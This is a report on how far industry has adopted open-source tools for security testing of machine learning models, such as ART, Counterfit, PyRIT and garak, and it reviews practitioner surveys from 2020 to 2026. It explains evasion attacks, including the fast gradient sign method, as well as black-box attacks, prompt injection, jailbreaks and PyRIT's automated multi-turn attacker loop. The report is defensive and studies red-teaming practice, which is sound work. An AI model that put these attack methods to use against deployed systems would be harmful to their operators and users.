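# Adoption of open-source machine learning security testing tools in industry

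## What the tools do and what counts as using them

Open-source tools for machine learning security testing are free programs that attack a trained model so that its owner can find weaknesses before an attacker does. Security staff call this kind of authorized attack red teaming. The best-known tools are the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) from IBM, Counterfit and PyRIT from Microsoft, and garak, which NVIDIA now maintains. ART has been available since 2018, so companies and public bodies have had years to adopt such tools. It is hard to tell whether they have, partly because "using" a tool can mean anything from trying it for an afternoon to running it as an automatic test that can stop a product launch.

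### Attacks that arrive through the input

A machine learning model uses a very large set of numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an output. The input might be a photograph or a sentence. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples. This doesn't guarantee correct outputs for inputs unlike the examples, and an attacker can choose the input. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes the classic case, in which an attacker adds a computed disturbance to the input that changes the model's prediction but not what people perceive.

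*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) defines an evasion attack as a small change ρ to an input x such that C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x), where C(x) is the class the model assigns to x. The attacker tries to keep ρ small by some agreed measure, such as the largest change to any one pixel. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose beforehand.

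An attacker who holds the model's parameters (a white-box attack) can calculate ρ. The simplest attack in ART, the fast gradient sign method, is x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, y is the correct label, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that raises the error for each pixel. The attack shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction, which raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to sum over, so shifts too small to see can together produce a wrong answer. This is only an approximation, and researchers still disagree about why models are so sensitive, but it explains why the attack takes little computation.

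Keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Nicolae and colleagues describe two such attacks. One builds a substitute model and attacks that, because input changes that fool one model often fool another. The other estimates the gradient from many queries. So a company that offers its model only through a web interface still has reason to test it.

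Attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, often require no calculus. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as text, and a user can write text that competes with the instructions (prompt injection) or gets the model to produce material its maker trained it to withhold (a jailbreak). Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, count anyone with internet access and a decent command of natural language as a possible attacker.

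### How this differs from scanning code

Some ordinary security scanners read source code and flag risky lines, and others compare the versions of installed packages with a public list of known flaws. Both kinds give the same result each time they run on the same code, and a finding identifies something a developer can patch. A machine learning model has no single line to patch because its behaviour comes from all its parameters acting together, so testers run it on hostile inputs and examine the outputs.

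In its launch post for PyRIT, Microsoft observed that repeating an attack on traditional software usually gives similar results, whereas the same input to a generative system can give different outputs because of the model itself, the application logic around it, or the plugins the system calls. One acceptable reply is therefore weak evidence that the system resists an attack. If a prompt makes a model misbehave one time in twenty, ten tries will miss the fault about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, treats repeated runs as a way to estimate how likely a failure is.

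Someone then has to define what counts as a failure. A buffer overflow is a flaw in any program, but a violent scene may be fine in a novelist's writing aid and unacceptable in a homework helper. Derczynski and colleagues make the strong claim that a model without a policy has no failure mode, and that getting nasty text out of it may be bad form without being a security issue. Microsoft's red team tests more broadly, covering both security failures and harms such as unfair or inaccurate content in the same exercise. On either view, a company needs to write down what its product should never produce before a test result means much, because the tool cannot determine that itself.

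Providers update hosted models while customers are using them, sometimes from one day to the next, so a test result can go out of date even if the customer's own code hasn't changed.

### The tools and where they came from

IBM Research posted the ART paper in July 2018 and released the code under the permissive MIT licence. ART is a Python library that implements published attacks for programmers to call. Version 1.0.0 contains eighteen evasion attacks, along with defences, checks for poisoned training data (data that an attacker tampered with before training), and metrics for how much an input must change to fool a model. ART is designed mainly for classifiers, especially image classifiers, though it also handles tabular models. The programmer wraps the model in an ART class with a fixed set of functions. One returns predictions, which are all a black-box attack needs, and others return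 gradients for white-box attacks. The attack code calls only the wrapper, so the same implementation works with models from nine machine learning packages, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and scikit-learn. Nicolae and colleagues wrote ART for researchers who benchmark new attacks and developers who ship applications.

Microsoft released Counterfit in 2021 for security staff who know how to break into systems but may never have trained a model. It is a command-line layer over ART and TextAttack, a similar library for models that process language. Users work with targets and ready-made attacks much as they would in Metasploit, a standard toolkit for attacking ordinary computer systems. Counterfit's built-in attacks cover evasion and model theft, and it logs each attempt so that data scientists can study the failures later. Microsoft built it by generalising scripts that had each targeted one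 of its own models.

Garak is a scanner that sends a prepared set of attack prompts to a language model and reports which succeeded. By July 2023 a working version was in a repository under the account of Leon Derczynski, a language technology researcher, and the project later moved to NVIDIA's account. Derczynski and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, which sends packets across a network and identifies machines and services from the responses. They meant it for security teams with little machine learning experience as well as for specialists. It can test anything that takes text and returns text, but it does not check the software around the model for problems such as weak access controls.

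Microsoft's red team built PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) after it turned to generative systems in 2022 and found that Counterfit no longer met its needs there. PyRIT began as one-off scripts and grew into a toolkit, which Microsoft released in 2024. It is an orchestration framework, a set of parts that testers use to script single-turn or multi-turn attacks and score the replies. Microsoft's preferred example is a test of one of its Copilot assistants, in which the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and, by Microsoft's own estimate, scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. In the post that gives this estimate, Microsoft stresses that PyRIT does not replace manual work. The *PyRIT* home page now also lists ready-made test scenarios and a graphical interface, CoPyRIT, for people who would rather type attacks themselves.

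A fifth tool, promptfoo, from a company of the same name, approaches the problem as software testing. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe it as driven by configuration. The user lists test cases and model endpoints in a YAML file (a plain-text settings format), plugins generate attacks, and the tool grades the replies automatically. Their description deserves a little caution because the paper presents a rival product, though Dheekonda has direct experience in the field as one of the engineers Microsoft credits for PyRIT.

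Writers on these tools label them differently. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) call both PyRIT and garak scanners for convenience, because each pairs a component that attacks with one that evaluates. The narrower labels are more useful for judging who can run a tool routinely, because they reflect how much work the user must do.

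| Tool | Kind | What the user supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | attack library | Python code that wraps the model and calls an attack, plus test data | altered inputs, from which the user computes error rates |
| Counterfit | command-line layer over attack libraries | a definition of the target, then typed commands | a log of attacks and their results |
| garak | scanner | the name of a model and access to it | failure rates for each weakness, with the replies |
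| PyRIT | orchestration framework | an objective, a target, a choice of attack and scoring, often a second model | stored conversations with scores |
| promptfoo | configuration-driven test tool | a YAML file of test cases and endpoints | graded test cases |

The categories of tool overlap. garak includes a probe in which a small language model converses with the target and adapts to its replies, and PyRIT has ready-made scenarios that make it more like a scanner.

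### One garak run

A garak run starts with a single command that names a model. Garak runs every probe in its collection unless the user selects a subset. According to its reference documentation, garak selects the probes and detectors, starts a generator, and then passes them all to a harness that manages the run.

The generator connects garak to the model under test, passing text in and returning the reply. It can load a model on the user's own machine, call a commercial provider, or reach any web address that returns text, so garak can test a company's finished chatbot as well as a bare model.

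Each probe looks for one kind of weakness. One tests whether a model that writes code will recommend software packages that do not exist, because an attacker could register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. A probe sends each of its prepared requests through the generator ten times by default, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the page from which users install the tool. Optional components called buffs can alter the requests on the way, for example by paraphrasing them or changing their encoding.

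A detector then examines every reply. To catch invented packages, it looks up each name in PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and counts a missing name as a hit. Other detectors search for telltale strings, and some use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise, for instance, toxic text. Looking up package names is about as reliable as detection gets. Most replies are harder to judge, and detectors make errors, at rates Brokman and colleagues have measured.

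At the end of a run, garak prints a row for each pairing of probe and detector. If a probe holds 84 prompts and each runs ten times, the row covers 840 replies. If 63 of those trip the detector, garak marks the row FAIL and gives an attack success rate of 63/840, or 7.5 per cent. According to garak's *Reading the results*, the program writes the full record to a report file that it updates during the run. A second file holds only the hits, and a summary web page groups the results under published lists of risks. Somebody then has to triage the hits, separating real problems from false alarms.

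A result such as 7.5 per cent is hard to judge on its own. Derczynski and colleagues thought it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because settings can differ between runs and a failure that matters in one product may not matter in another. But garak's documentation describes a way to compare a target with a group of reference models. It takes the target's pass rate (one minus the attack success rate), subtracts the group's average and divides the difference by the group's spread, so a positive score means better than average. This helps a team that doesn't know what to expect, but a better-than-average score is little evidence that a product is fit to ship.

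### One multi-turn attack in PyRIT

garak's standard probes follow a set plan. A multi-turn attack, as Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes it, sends several messages in one conversation and, in most versions, writes each new message in the light of the previous reply.

Suppose a bank uses PyRIT to test whether its customer chatbot will disclose another customer's details. The tester writes that objective in plain language and chooses an attacker model, a second language model that writes the messages. The attacker model drafts an opening message. A converter may then translate it, rephrase it or put it in a Word document, and testers can apply several converters in sequence. PyRIT sends the result to the target, here the bank's chatbot, and a scorer checks the reply against the objective. Scorers serve the same purpose as garak's detectors and may use fixed rules, a classifier or another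 language model. If the scorer finds no disclosure, the attacker model receives the reply and tries again. PyRIT stores every exchange.

The loop stops when the scorer reports success or the attack reaches its turn limit, which is ten by default in Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, the reference page for the basic form of this attack. If a language model also does the scoring, a full attempt can take thirty model calls, ten each for attacker, target and scorer, while a single prompt and its score take two. Multi-turn attacks need more calls but, Microsoft writes, tend to draw out harmful replies more reliably. The attacker model works best without content moderation, since a filtered model may refuse to write the attacks. A company that wants to run this properly therefore needs an unfiltered model, which some security departments will be reluctant to approve.

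### Five levels of use

Software companies usually automate at least some of their testing. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests software at each code change. Similarly, an MLOps pipeline automatically trains, tests, registers, deploys and monitors models. Either can include a release gate, an automatic test that must pass before a release can go ahead. This section divides "using" a security tool into five levels.

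1. Knows the tool. A practitioner, meaning someone who builds, runs or secures machine learning systems as a job outside academic research, recognises the name and roughly what it does, and has never run it.
2. Has tried it. Someone ran it at least once, perhaps on a demonstration model, and no product depended on the outcome.
3. Uses it from time to time. A team runs it repeatedly against the organisation's own systems, but only when somebody decides to, typically in a red-team exercise before a large launch.
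4. Runs it at every release. Each new version goes through the tool as a matter of routine and the results go to somebody, but the release goes ahead whatever they are.
5. Lets it block a release. A result beyond a preset limit stops the release until someone fixes the problem or formally overrides the test.

A weekly scan that runs regardless of releases counts as occasional use, unless every version goes through it before shipping. The level applies to one team and one product, so one team with a gate does not put a large company at the top of the scale. A gate with a limit so loose that nothing ever fails still meets the definition of blocking, though it has little effect.

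Running a tool at every release instead of occasionally mostly takes engineering, since someone has to automate it, pay for the model calls and keep it working. Using it to block releases also requires someone to decide what failure rate stops a launch, because a test of a language model returns a rate. Even with a limit of zero hits, results can vary for an unchanged model. With ten tries per run of the earlier prompt that fails one time in twenty, the model would pass roughly three runs in five and fail the others. Developers who expect CI to give the same result for the same code will find this hard to trust.

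Who uses a tool matters as well as the level of use they reach. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that its red team routinely used Counterfit and that it was piloting the tool during development, to catch problems before production. Its red team later credited PyRIT, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, with a shift from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. Both accounts put Microsoft at use from time to time or above, but Microsoft made both tools. Its staff can easily consult the developers, the tools were built around its own systems, and nobody needs procurement approval to use them. An outside firm has none of these advantages, so a maker's experience is weak evidence about what others do.

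Toolmakers also make claims about other people's use, and these need careful reading. Microsoft wrote that partners of various sizes, including governmental organisations, tested Counterfit on their own models before release, which amounts to a trial. The same post quotes an Airbus researcher who welcomed the release of such tools but did not report using them. According to the website of NVIDIA's *garak*, many companies have built successful products on the tool. If so, those companies use it heavily, and their customers may be running it without knowing. The claim doesn't show whether any customer runs the product at each release.

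Different kinds of evidence can establish different levels of use. Interviews and surveys can in principle cover all five, but the answers are self-reports, and asking only whether a team "uses" a tool does not distinguish an occasional run from a release gate. Download counts show that some machine fetched a package, which is at best evidence that someone tried it, and an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day. Public code repositories are better evidence because a team's CI settings can show that a tool runs at every change and whether a failure stops the process, though most commercial code is private. An account by a named organisation can establish any level if it describes how the tool runs, but firms choose what they publish. Integrations with CI and MLOps products show that a tool can be run at every release, but not how many teams do this. Controlled tests and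 explanations from tool makers and red teamers do not establish any level of use by themselves, but they can help explain teams' decisions, such as why a team that trusts garak in an exercise might refuse to let it stop a launch.

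## Interviews and surveys of machine learning practitioners, 2020 to 2023

Six studies published between 2020 and 2023 asked people who build machine learning systems how they protect them. The last survey ended in July 2023, when garak had just been released and PyRIT was not yet public, and its researchers excluded people who worked only with ChatGPT or similar systems. The studies therefore describe practice before most companies used language models, when the available tools were ART, a few similar libraries and, from 2021, Counterfit. They cover tools less than their titles suggest, because most of the researchers were more interested in which attacks people feared.

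### Twenty-eight organisations in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. At some organisations, one person did both jobs. Adversarial machine learning is the usual academic name for the study of attacks on models and defences against them. All the authors worked at Microsoft, which makes Counterfit.

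The sample leaned towards organisations likely to be well prepared. Of the 28, 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government, including ten cybersecurity firms. Kumar and colleagues included only organisations with fairly mature machine learning work, and no startups. Even so, only 5 of the 28 reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. In 2020, using an attack library required a programmer who could choose an attack and interpret the result, so probably few organisations beyond those five could have used one competently.

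Kumar and colleagues give two versions of the study's main figure on tools. In the introduction, they report that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and were looking for guidance, but in the findings they give the figure as 22 of 25. The second figure leaves out three government organisations that did not answer the question satisfactorily, and a table of the remaining answers has 3 yes and 22 no. Kumar and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. They may have counted the three non-answers as "no" in the introduction (22 + 3 = 25), or they may have confused the number of answers with the number of noes. The percentages barely differ (88 against 89), but 22 of 25 is the better figure to quote because 25 of 28 treats missing answers as negative ones.

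Neither version measures whether anyone used ART. The question above the table is whether the organisation secures its machine learning systems today. That is broader than whether it has the right tools, which here include tools for detecting and responding to attacks as well as for testing. A firm could have tried ART, found it unhelpful and truthfully answered no, while one that answered yes might have meant that it strictly controlled access to the model.

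Kumar and colleagues then listed the parts of the Security Development Lifecycle that had no equivalent in machine learning. The lifecycle is a set of practices that Microsoft introduced after a computer worm hit its servers in 2001.

| Stage | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Building the model | a curated collection of known attacks; secure coding practices for machine learning; static and dynamic analysis; auditing and logging; monitoring that feeds the security team's existing alert systems |
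| Preparing to deploy | automated security tools in the deployment pipeline; red teaming; centres where outsiders can inspect a system |
| Under attack | a register of vulnerabilities with severity scores; plans for responding to incidents; forensics; ways to patch a model |

The researchers wrote this list themselves, drawing on the interviews, so it isn't a tally of what interviewees requested. Only a few of the items are testing tools. Kumar and colleagues found little static analysis, which examines code without running it, for adversarial machine learning. For dynamic analysis, which runs the system and observes its behavior, they named three libraries, ART, CleverHans and SecML, that they thought offered some degree of testing. They wanted future work to extend this to attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data.

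The interviewees' worries help explain that wish. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning of their training data, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks. (The table adds up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) The libraries available in 2020, including ART, were strongest on evasion, which these organisations ranked low.

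Some interviewees also had little reason to look for a testing tool because they assumed that somebody else had done the testing. Many security analysts expected the algorithms in packages such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be hardened against attack already, because large companies had published them. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

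Kumar and colleagues hoped that developers would eventually run attack tests in continuous integration, alongside the ordinary checks, so that engineers could find and fix problems without having to learn many extra tools or a process foreign to their daily work. They presented this in 2020 as a proposal to researchers and gave no example of a company that did it.

### Questions about libraries

A year later, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, came closest to asking directly. In an online questionnaire, they asked 83 participants whether they were familiar with each of eight libraries for security and privacy in machine learning, and whether they had used it. The researchers used free-text answers from an earlier pilot, with 41 people from AI-related companies in eleven European countries and 32 students, to choose the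 libraries. This sensibly avoided a list that nobody recognised, but it also favoured libraries that people already knew, so familiarity with these eight would tend to overstate familiarity with such libraries in general.

The list also mixes libraries with different purposes. A privacy library usually protects training data, while an attack library is used to try to break a model, so someone who has used "a security or privacy library" may never have attacked a model. Boenisch and colleagues found that awareness of threats and protective measures was comparatively low overall, and that it rose with years of working in machine learning but not with academic education. Respondents knew privacy methods less well than security methods. In their review of the field, the researchers also gave their own judgement, not drawn from the survey, that most privacy libraries were new and hard for non-experts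 to use.

The largest survey up to that point, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), put 32 questions to 139 practitioners but did not ask about named tools. The closest item was a checklist of seven measures that an organisation might take to secure its AI, such as written guidelines, a human overseer or "security testing". *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a shorter workshop paper on the same 139 people, reports that respondents saw security testing defined as testing how well an AI system resists unauthorised outsiders who try to alter its use or performance or exploit its weaknesses. A respondent could reasonably have ticked that box for running ART, but also for a conventional test of the web server in front of the model.

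The researchers analysed how many boxes each person ticked but did not report how many people ticked "security testing". Even a rough figure would have set some limit on estimates of how many used testing tools. The clearest sign of deliberate testing in the published replies is a remark by one respondent, who had seen poisoning and evasion attacks during a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. The respondent did not name a tool.

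Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners for *Industrial practitioners’ mental models of adversarial machine learning* and found that they often confused machine learning security with threats and defences that have no direct connection to machine learning. The interviewees also thought about security across a whole workflow with many components, whereas most academic research considers a single model. The study concerned how practitioners understand attacks, not which tools they use, but its findings could affect how they judge those tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) attacks one model at a time, so a practitioner who worries about the whole workflow could reasonably conclude that it deals with a small part of the problem.

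The last of the six studies, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 271 practitioners between 21 April and 6 July 2023. Its aim was to compare the access outsiders have to real systems, such as whether they can query a model and how many times, with the assumptions in academic papers. None of the 43 questions concerned security testing tools. The survey did find that 88.8 per cent of respondents used open-source code, but that question was about the code they used to develop their models, and the other options were code they had written themselves (90.5 per cent) and proprietary products (36.5 per cent). The figure would include anyone who builds models with PyTorch, so it is not evidence that people use open-source attack tools.

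### Testing without tools

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 practitioners, mostly data scientists and data engineers, about how they learn, how their teams build and release models, and what gets in the way of defending those models. To avoid steering the conversation, the interviewers did not raise security while people described their backgrounds and projects. They later asked what each person knew about adversarial machine learning, then defined it so that everyone answered the remaining questions about the same thing.

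Almost none of the 21 interviewees had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, or had considered doing so. None monitored a running model for attacks. They did evaluate their models, but with standard accuracy measures on ordinary data. Mink and colleagues add in their conference slides that some participants tried unusual inputs, though not comprehensively, and that their adversarial testing was manual and improvised. They give the example of a data scientist with four years' experience, who forecast finances and detected faulty car parts, and who would ask colleagues to feed a new model any input they liked, promising, "I’ll give you a treat if you can break the model."

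This manual testing was a basic form of red teaming that cost almost nothing and needed no software. It would miss most of what ART finds, because people who type in odd values by hand will not find the small, precisely calculated changes that an evasion attack uses. In a survey that asked only whether the team "does adversarial testing", this person might well have answered yes.

Mink and colleagues' slides list a lack of tools among the barriers to assessing threats, and their paper reports that participants had no access to production-ready defences. By then ART had been public for five years and Counterfit for two, so the participants must either have not known about such tools or have thought them unsuitable. Mink and colleagues seem to suspect that lack of awareness was at least part of the reason, because they recommend that experts in defence make the tools better known. They also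 recommend that experts make assessment and monitoring more accessible, so they were considering usability as well. Tool makers and professional red teamers have since given their own explanations.

Mink and colleagues interviewed people who build models, and several of them knew little about what their security colleagues did, so the interviews may have missed tools that security teams used. One interviewee, a data scientist and manager in banking, described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked on a project with it. This interviewee might not have known if that team had been running Counterfit against the bank's models. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by interviewing both model builders and security staff.

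The finding of "nearly none of 21" does not support an industry-wide percentage. Mink and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how common anything was. Even if none of 21 randomly chosen practitioners had tested their models, up to about 13 per cent of all practitioners could still be doing so, at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05).

### Recruiting through ART's own community

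People who answer a survey on machine learning security may be unusually interested in the subject, and the way Grosse and colleagues recruited their 139 practitioners made this more likely. They started with their own contacts, then found that direct messages worked better than social media posts, so they joined online communities for practitioners and wrote to members on Slack. The workshop paper names four of these communities, and two have a connection with IBM, which made ART. One is ART's own community, "adversarial robustness toolbox", and the other is the Watson Developer Community, Watson being an IBM brand. In the acknowledgements, Grosse and colleagues also thank a Beat Busser for help with recruitment, almost certainly the B. Buesser listed as an author of ART.

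Recruiting from ART's community was reasonable, because people who understand questions about poisoning and evasion are hard to find. But it would raise any figure for awareness of ART, possibly by a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of all practitioners know ART, and that a fifth of a survey's respondents come from ART's community, where everybody knows it. The survey would then find that 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 per cent know the tool, nearly three times the true share. Grosse and colleagues do not break their sample down by community, so nobody can calculate the real effect from their description.

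The researchers checked that their respondents resembled those in a much larger survey by Kaggle, a data science platform, in gender, age and education. This check is useful, but it can't show whether members of ART's community were overrepresented, since they may be of the same age and hold the same degrees as practitioners who have never heard of ART. Refusals probably also skewed the sample toward people familiar with machine learning security. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their area.

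The survey has no figure on ART awareness, but the bias probably affects other numbers relevant to tools. Of the 139 respondents, 28.7 per cent reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning, meaning they had taken a lecture or intense course in it. That is well above the 18 per cent of organisations (5 of 28) with working knowledge in Kumar and colleagues' interviews. The questions differed and the studies were two years apart, but some of the gap may come from where the researchers recruited. Respondents with this knowledge also reported more security measures, 3.45 on average against 2.72 for the rest. Grosse and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, though they give its p-value as 0.0024 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix. If the link is real, a sample with too many knowledgeable people will also make organisations look better defended than they are.

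Because the survey's sample was skewed towards ART's users, one extra question asking whether respondents had used ART could have given a useful upper limit on its use across the industry. If few of them had, the share in the wider industry would almost certainly have been lower still.

The other studies' samples are also skewed. For the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues recruited on LinkedIn and in Slack communities, including one for MLSecOps, the practice of building security into MLOps pipelines. Members of that community are more likely than most to know the tools, although the researchers aimed for a broader group and did not require a background in security. Mink and colleagues recruited on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. Applicants needed at least a year's experience with data or predictive models at a company, but did not need to know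 about security. Recruiting this way probably lowered the chance of interviewing anyone who worked alongside a red team.

### The levels of use these answers can establish

The five levels of use range from knowing a tool's name to letting it block a release. Only Boenisch and colleagues asked questions that match any of these levels directly. Being familiar with a library is level 1, and having used it is level 2. The answers cannot establish a higher level because they do not distinguish a single trial from regular use.

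The studies provide only negative evidence about level 4 (running a tool at every release) and level 5 (letting the tool stop a release), though that evidence is fairly good for the people studied. If almost none of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed tested models against attacks before release, hardly any can have done so routinely with any tool. The 22 organisations that told Kumar and colleagues that they did not secure their machine learning systems cannot have required models to pass an attack test before release, and most of them had strong reasons to care about security. The three that said they did secure their systems could have been at any level, or at none if they relied on access controls.

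These studies provide the least evidence about level 3, occasional use in a red-team exercise. Such use would also be the easiest to miss, because a security team can run a tool against a model twice a year without the model's developers hearing of it. Only Kumar and colleagues deliberately interviewed security staff, and they did so before Counterfit existed, when Facebook was the only company they could name with a red team for AI. Researchers did not interview professional red teamers about their tools until later.

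## Interviews and surveys since generative AI

A company can test its chatbot with an open-source tool such as garak or PyRIT, its own scripts, a commercial product, or people typing hostile prompts by hand. Since 2024, researchers have interviewed some of the people who do this work, and security companies have surveyed many more. They have learned a fair amount about how much testing goes on and what people think of automation, but much less about which of these methods people use, because they rarely asked about tools by name.

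### Red teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI systems or worked closely with people who did. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 participants, six worked at technology companies, two at firms that red-team for clients, two on government projects and five at universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

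The interviewers asked whether participants used automated tools or databases for red teaming, and how helpful these were compared with human colleagues. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools. Individual participants called these tools "not consistent with our needs", "low performance" and "not accurate". Only five of the 15 were academics, so at least six of the eleven worked at companies or on government projects.

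Ren and colleagues named no tool in their question or findings. Their definition covered any software that automates part of a red-team exercise, and their example was an automated penetration testing tool, which may have nothing to do with machine learning. A participant who dismissed the available tools might therefore have meant garak, a commercial product or a content filter the company already had. The most detailed complaint came from a red teamer at a social media company, who said that automated tools could not judge some content accurately and that people still had to review it. This complaint is about detectors and could apply equally to free and paid scanners.

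Much of the work these people described was manual. A crisis management expert working on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. At the social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords. People used scripts and language models when they needed a lot of material. One outsourced red teamer wanted large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed into a system, so he wrote scripts to collect examples from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each one into many versions. His whole team adopted the method.

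A ready-made scanner might well be a poor fit for the keyword task, since a fixed set of general jailbreak prompts is unlikely to make a model produce specific forbidden terms. Ren and colleagues don't say whether participants had this in mind.

Eleven interview participants said red teaming started only after the software was complete, and four said it took place just before public release. One red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another said managers who were furious about his team's results ordered it to stop its attacks. These are one-sided accounts from a few people, but an automatic test that could block a launch would presumably face similar resistance from managers.

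Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so some of the 15 may know each other and share opinions. They excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing, because the study concerned harm to users. An attack library such as ART would be more useful for industrial systems of that kind, so the study provides no evidence about ART.

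### People who build collections of attack prompts

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. Alvarado Garcia works at IBM Research, where ART began, but the study is not about ART. Most interviewees were outside industry, including 15 PhD students and one high school student. Three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry accepted, compared with 19 of the 60 others. The researchers note that red teaming in industry is often confidential, which probably explains part of the difference.

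The interviews are still useful because they show how people build their own automation. One participant filtered prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, then used Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, to keep only the prompts whose replies it marked as harmful. Another scored replies with a keyword search, his own evaluator, and StrongREJECT, a published method that uses a language model as judge. A third had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, and said that nobody could read them all.

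These researchers automated the judging because they had too many replies to read, while the testers in China judged by hand because they did not trust the automated verdicts. Mistakes probably matter less to the researchers, who can tolerate some wrong verdicts when they report an average over thousands of replies. A social media company may have to answer for a single forbidden comment.

Some of the parts that the dataset builders combined are free to download, so many of the 22 could truthfully answer in a survey that they use open-source tools for red teaming. That answer would not mean that they had ever run garak, or that any product had been tested before release.

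### What the industry surveys count

Industry surveys reach far more people than interviews, but their headline numbers are easy to misread. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 61 per cent of security practitioners now use AI in red team work, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes the result on its *SEC536* course page as "Red teaming moved from minority to majority practice in a single year".

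The figure covers the use of AI to carry out attacks, mostly against ordinary systems. Respondents most often mentioned two benefits, help with writing up remediation steps and more realistic threat simulations, and their main worry was that automated attacks would do real damage in production. The figure would include a tester who has a chatbot draft a phishing email for an exercise. It might also include a tester who runs PyRIT against a chatbot, because PyRIT can use a language model to write its attacks, but the figure does not distinguish between these two uses.

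Bromiley also reports that 32 per cent of organisations use "open-source AI tools" for cybersecurity. The question was about AI tools for security work, and the other options included Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure how many people use open-source tools to test AI.

In Bromiley's survey, the most common activity security teams reported for governing AI was AI security assessments and penetration testing, at 30 per cent. Collaboration on secure deployment followed at 26 per cent, risk frameworks and policies at 19, and monitoring for breaches at 16. These shares add up to 91 per cent, while those in the survey's "select all that apply" questions about tools and tasks add up to well over 100, so respondents could probably choose only one activity. If so, 30 per cent is the share whose main activity is testing, and the share that does any testing is higher. But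 the question may have gone only to the 76 per cent whose teams have a role in governing AI, in which case the 30 per cent would be about 23 per cent of all respondents (0.30 × 0.76).

An "assessment" need not involve an attack. Bromiley found that 69 per cent of organisations run AI-specific assessments of their suppliers, yet 47 per cent of the same pool trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. He concludes that those assessments must amount to filling in forms.

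Other publishers measured different things. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 29 per cent of organisations have tested their AI security. (A CISO is a chief information security officer.) An organisation might count as having done so after a single conventional test of the server behind a chatbot. In 2024, according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*, 14 per cent of IT leaders told the security company HiddenLayer that their firms were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on AI models. That is closer to what garak and ART do, but the figure combines planning with testing, and a firm could be planning tests without having run any.

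HiddenLayer surveyed 250 IT and security leaders for its *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026). The report's landing page describes adversarial testing as "uneven" but gives no figure. It also mentions research from more than 500 security professionals, so anyone quoting the report should check which group a figure comes from.

Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 300 security leaders in the United States. According to Pentera's press release, 11 per cent of CISOs have security tools designed specifically to protect AI systems. According to a summary, Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026), 75 per cent use their existing controls. A CISO whose team runs garak every week could still report having no AI-specific protection tools, because garak finds weaknesses but does not block hostile prompts as a filter does.

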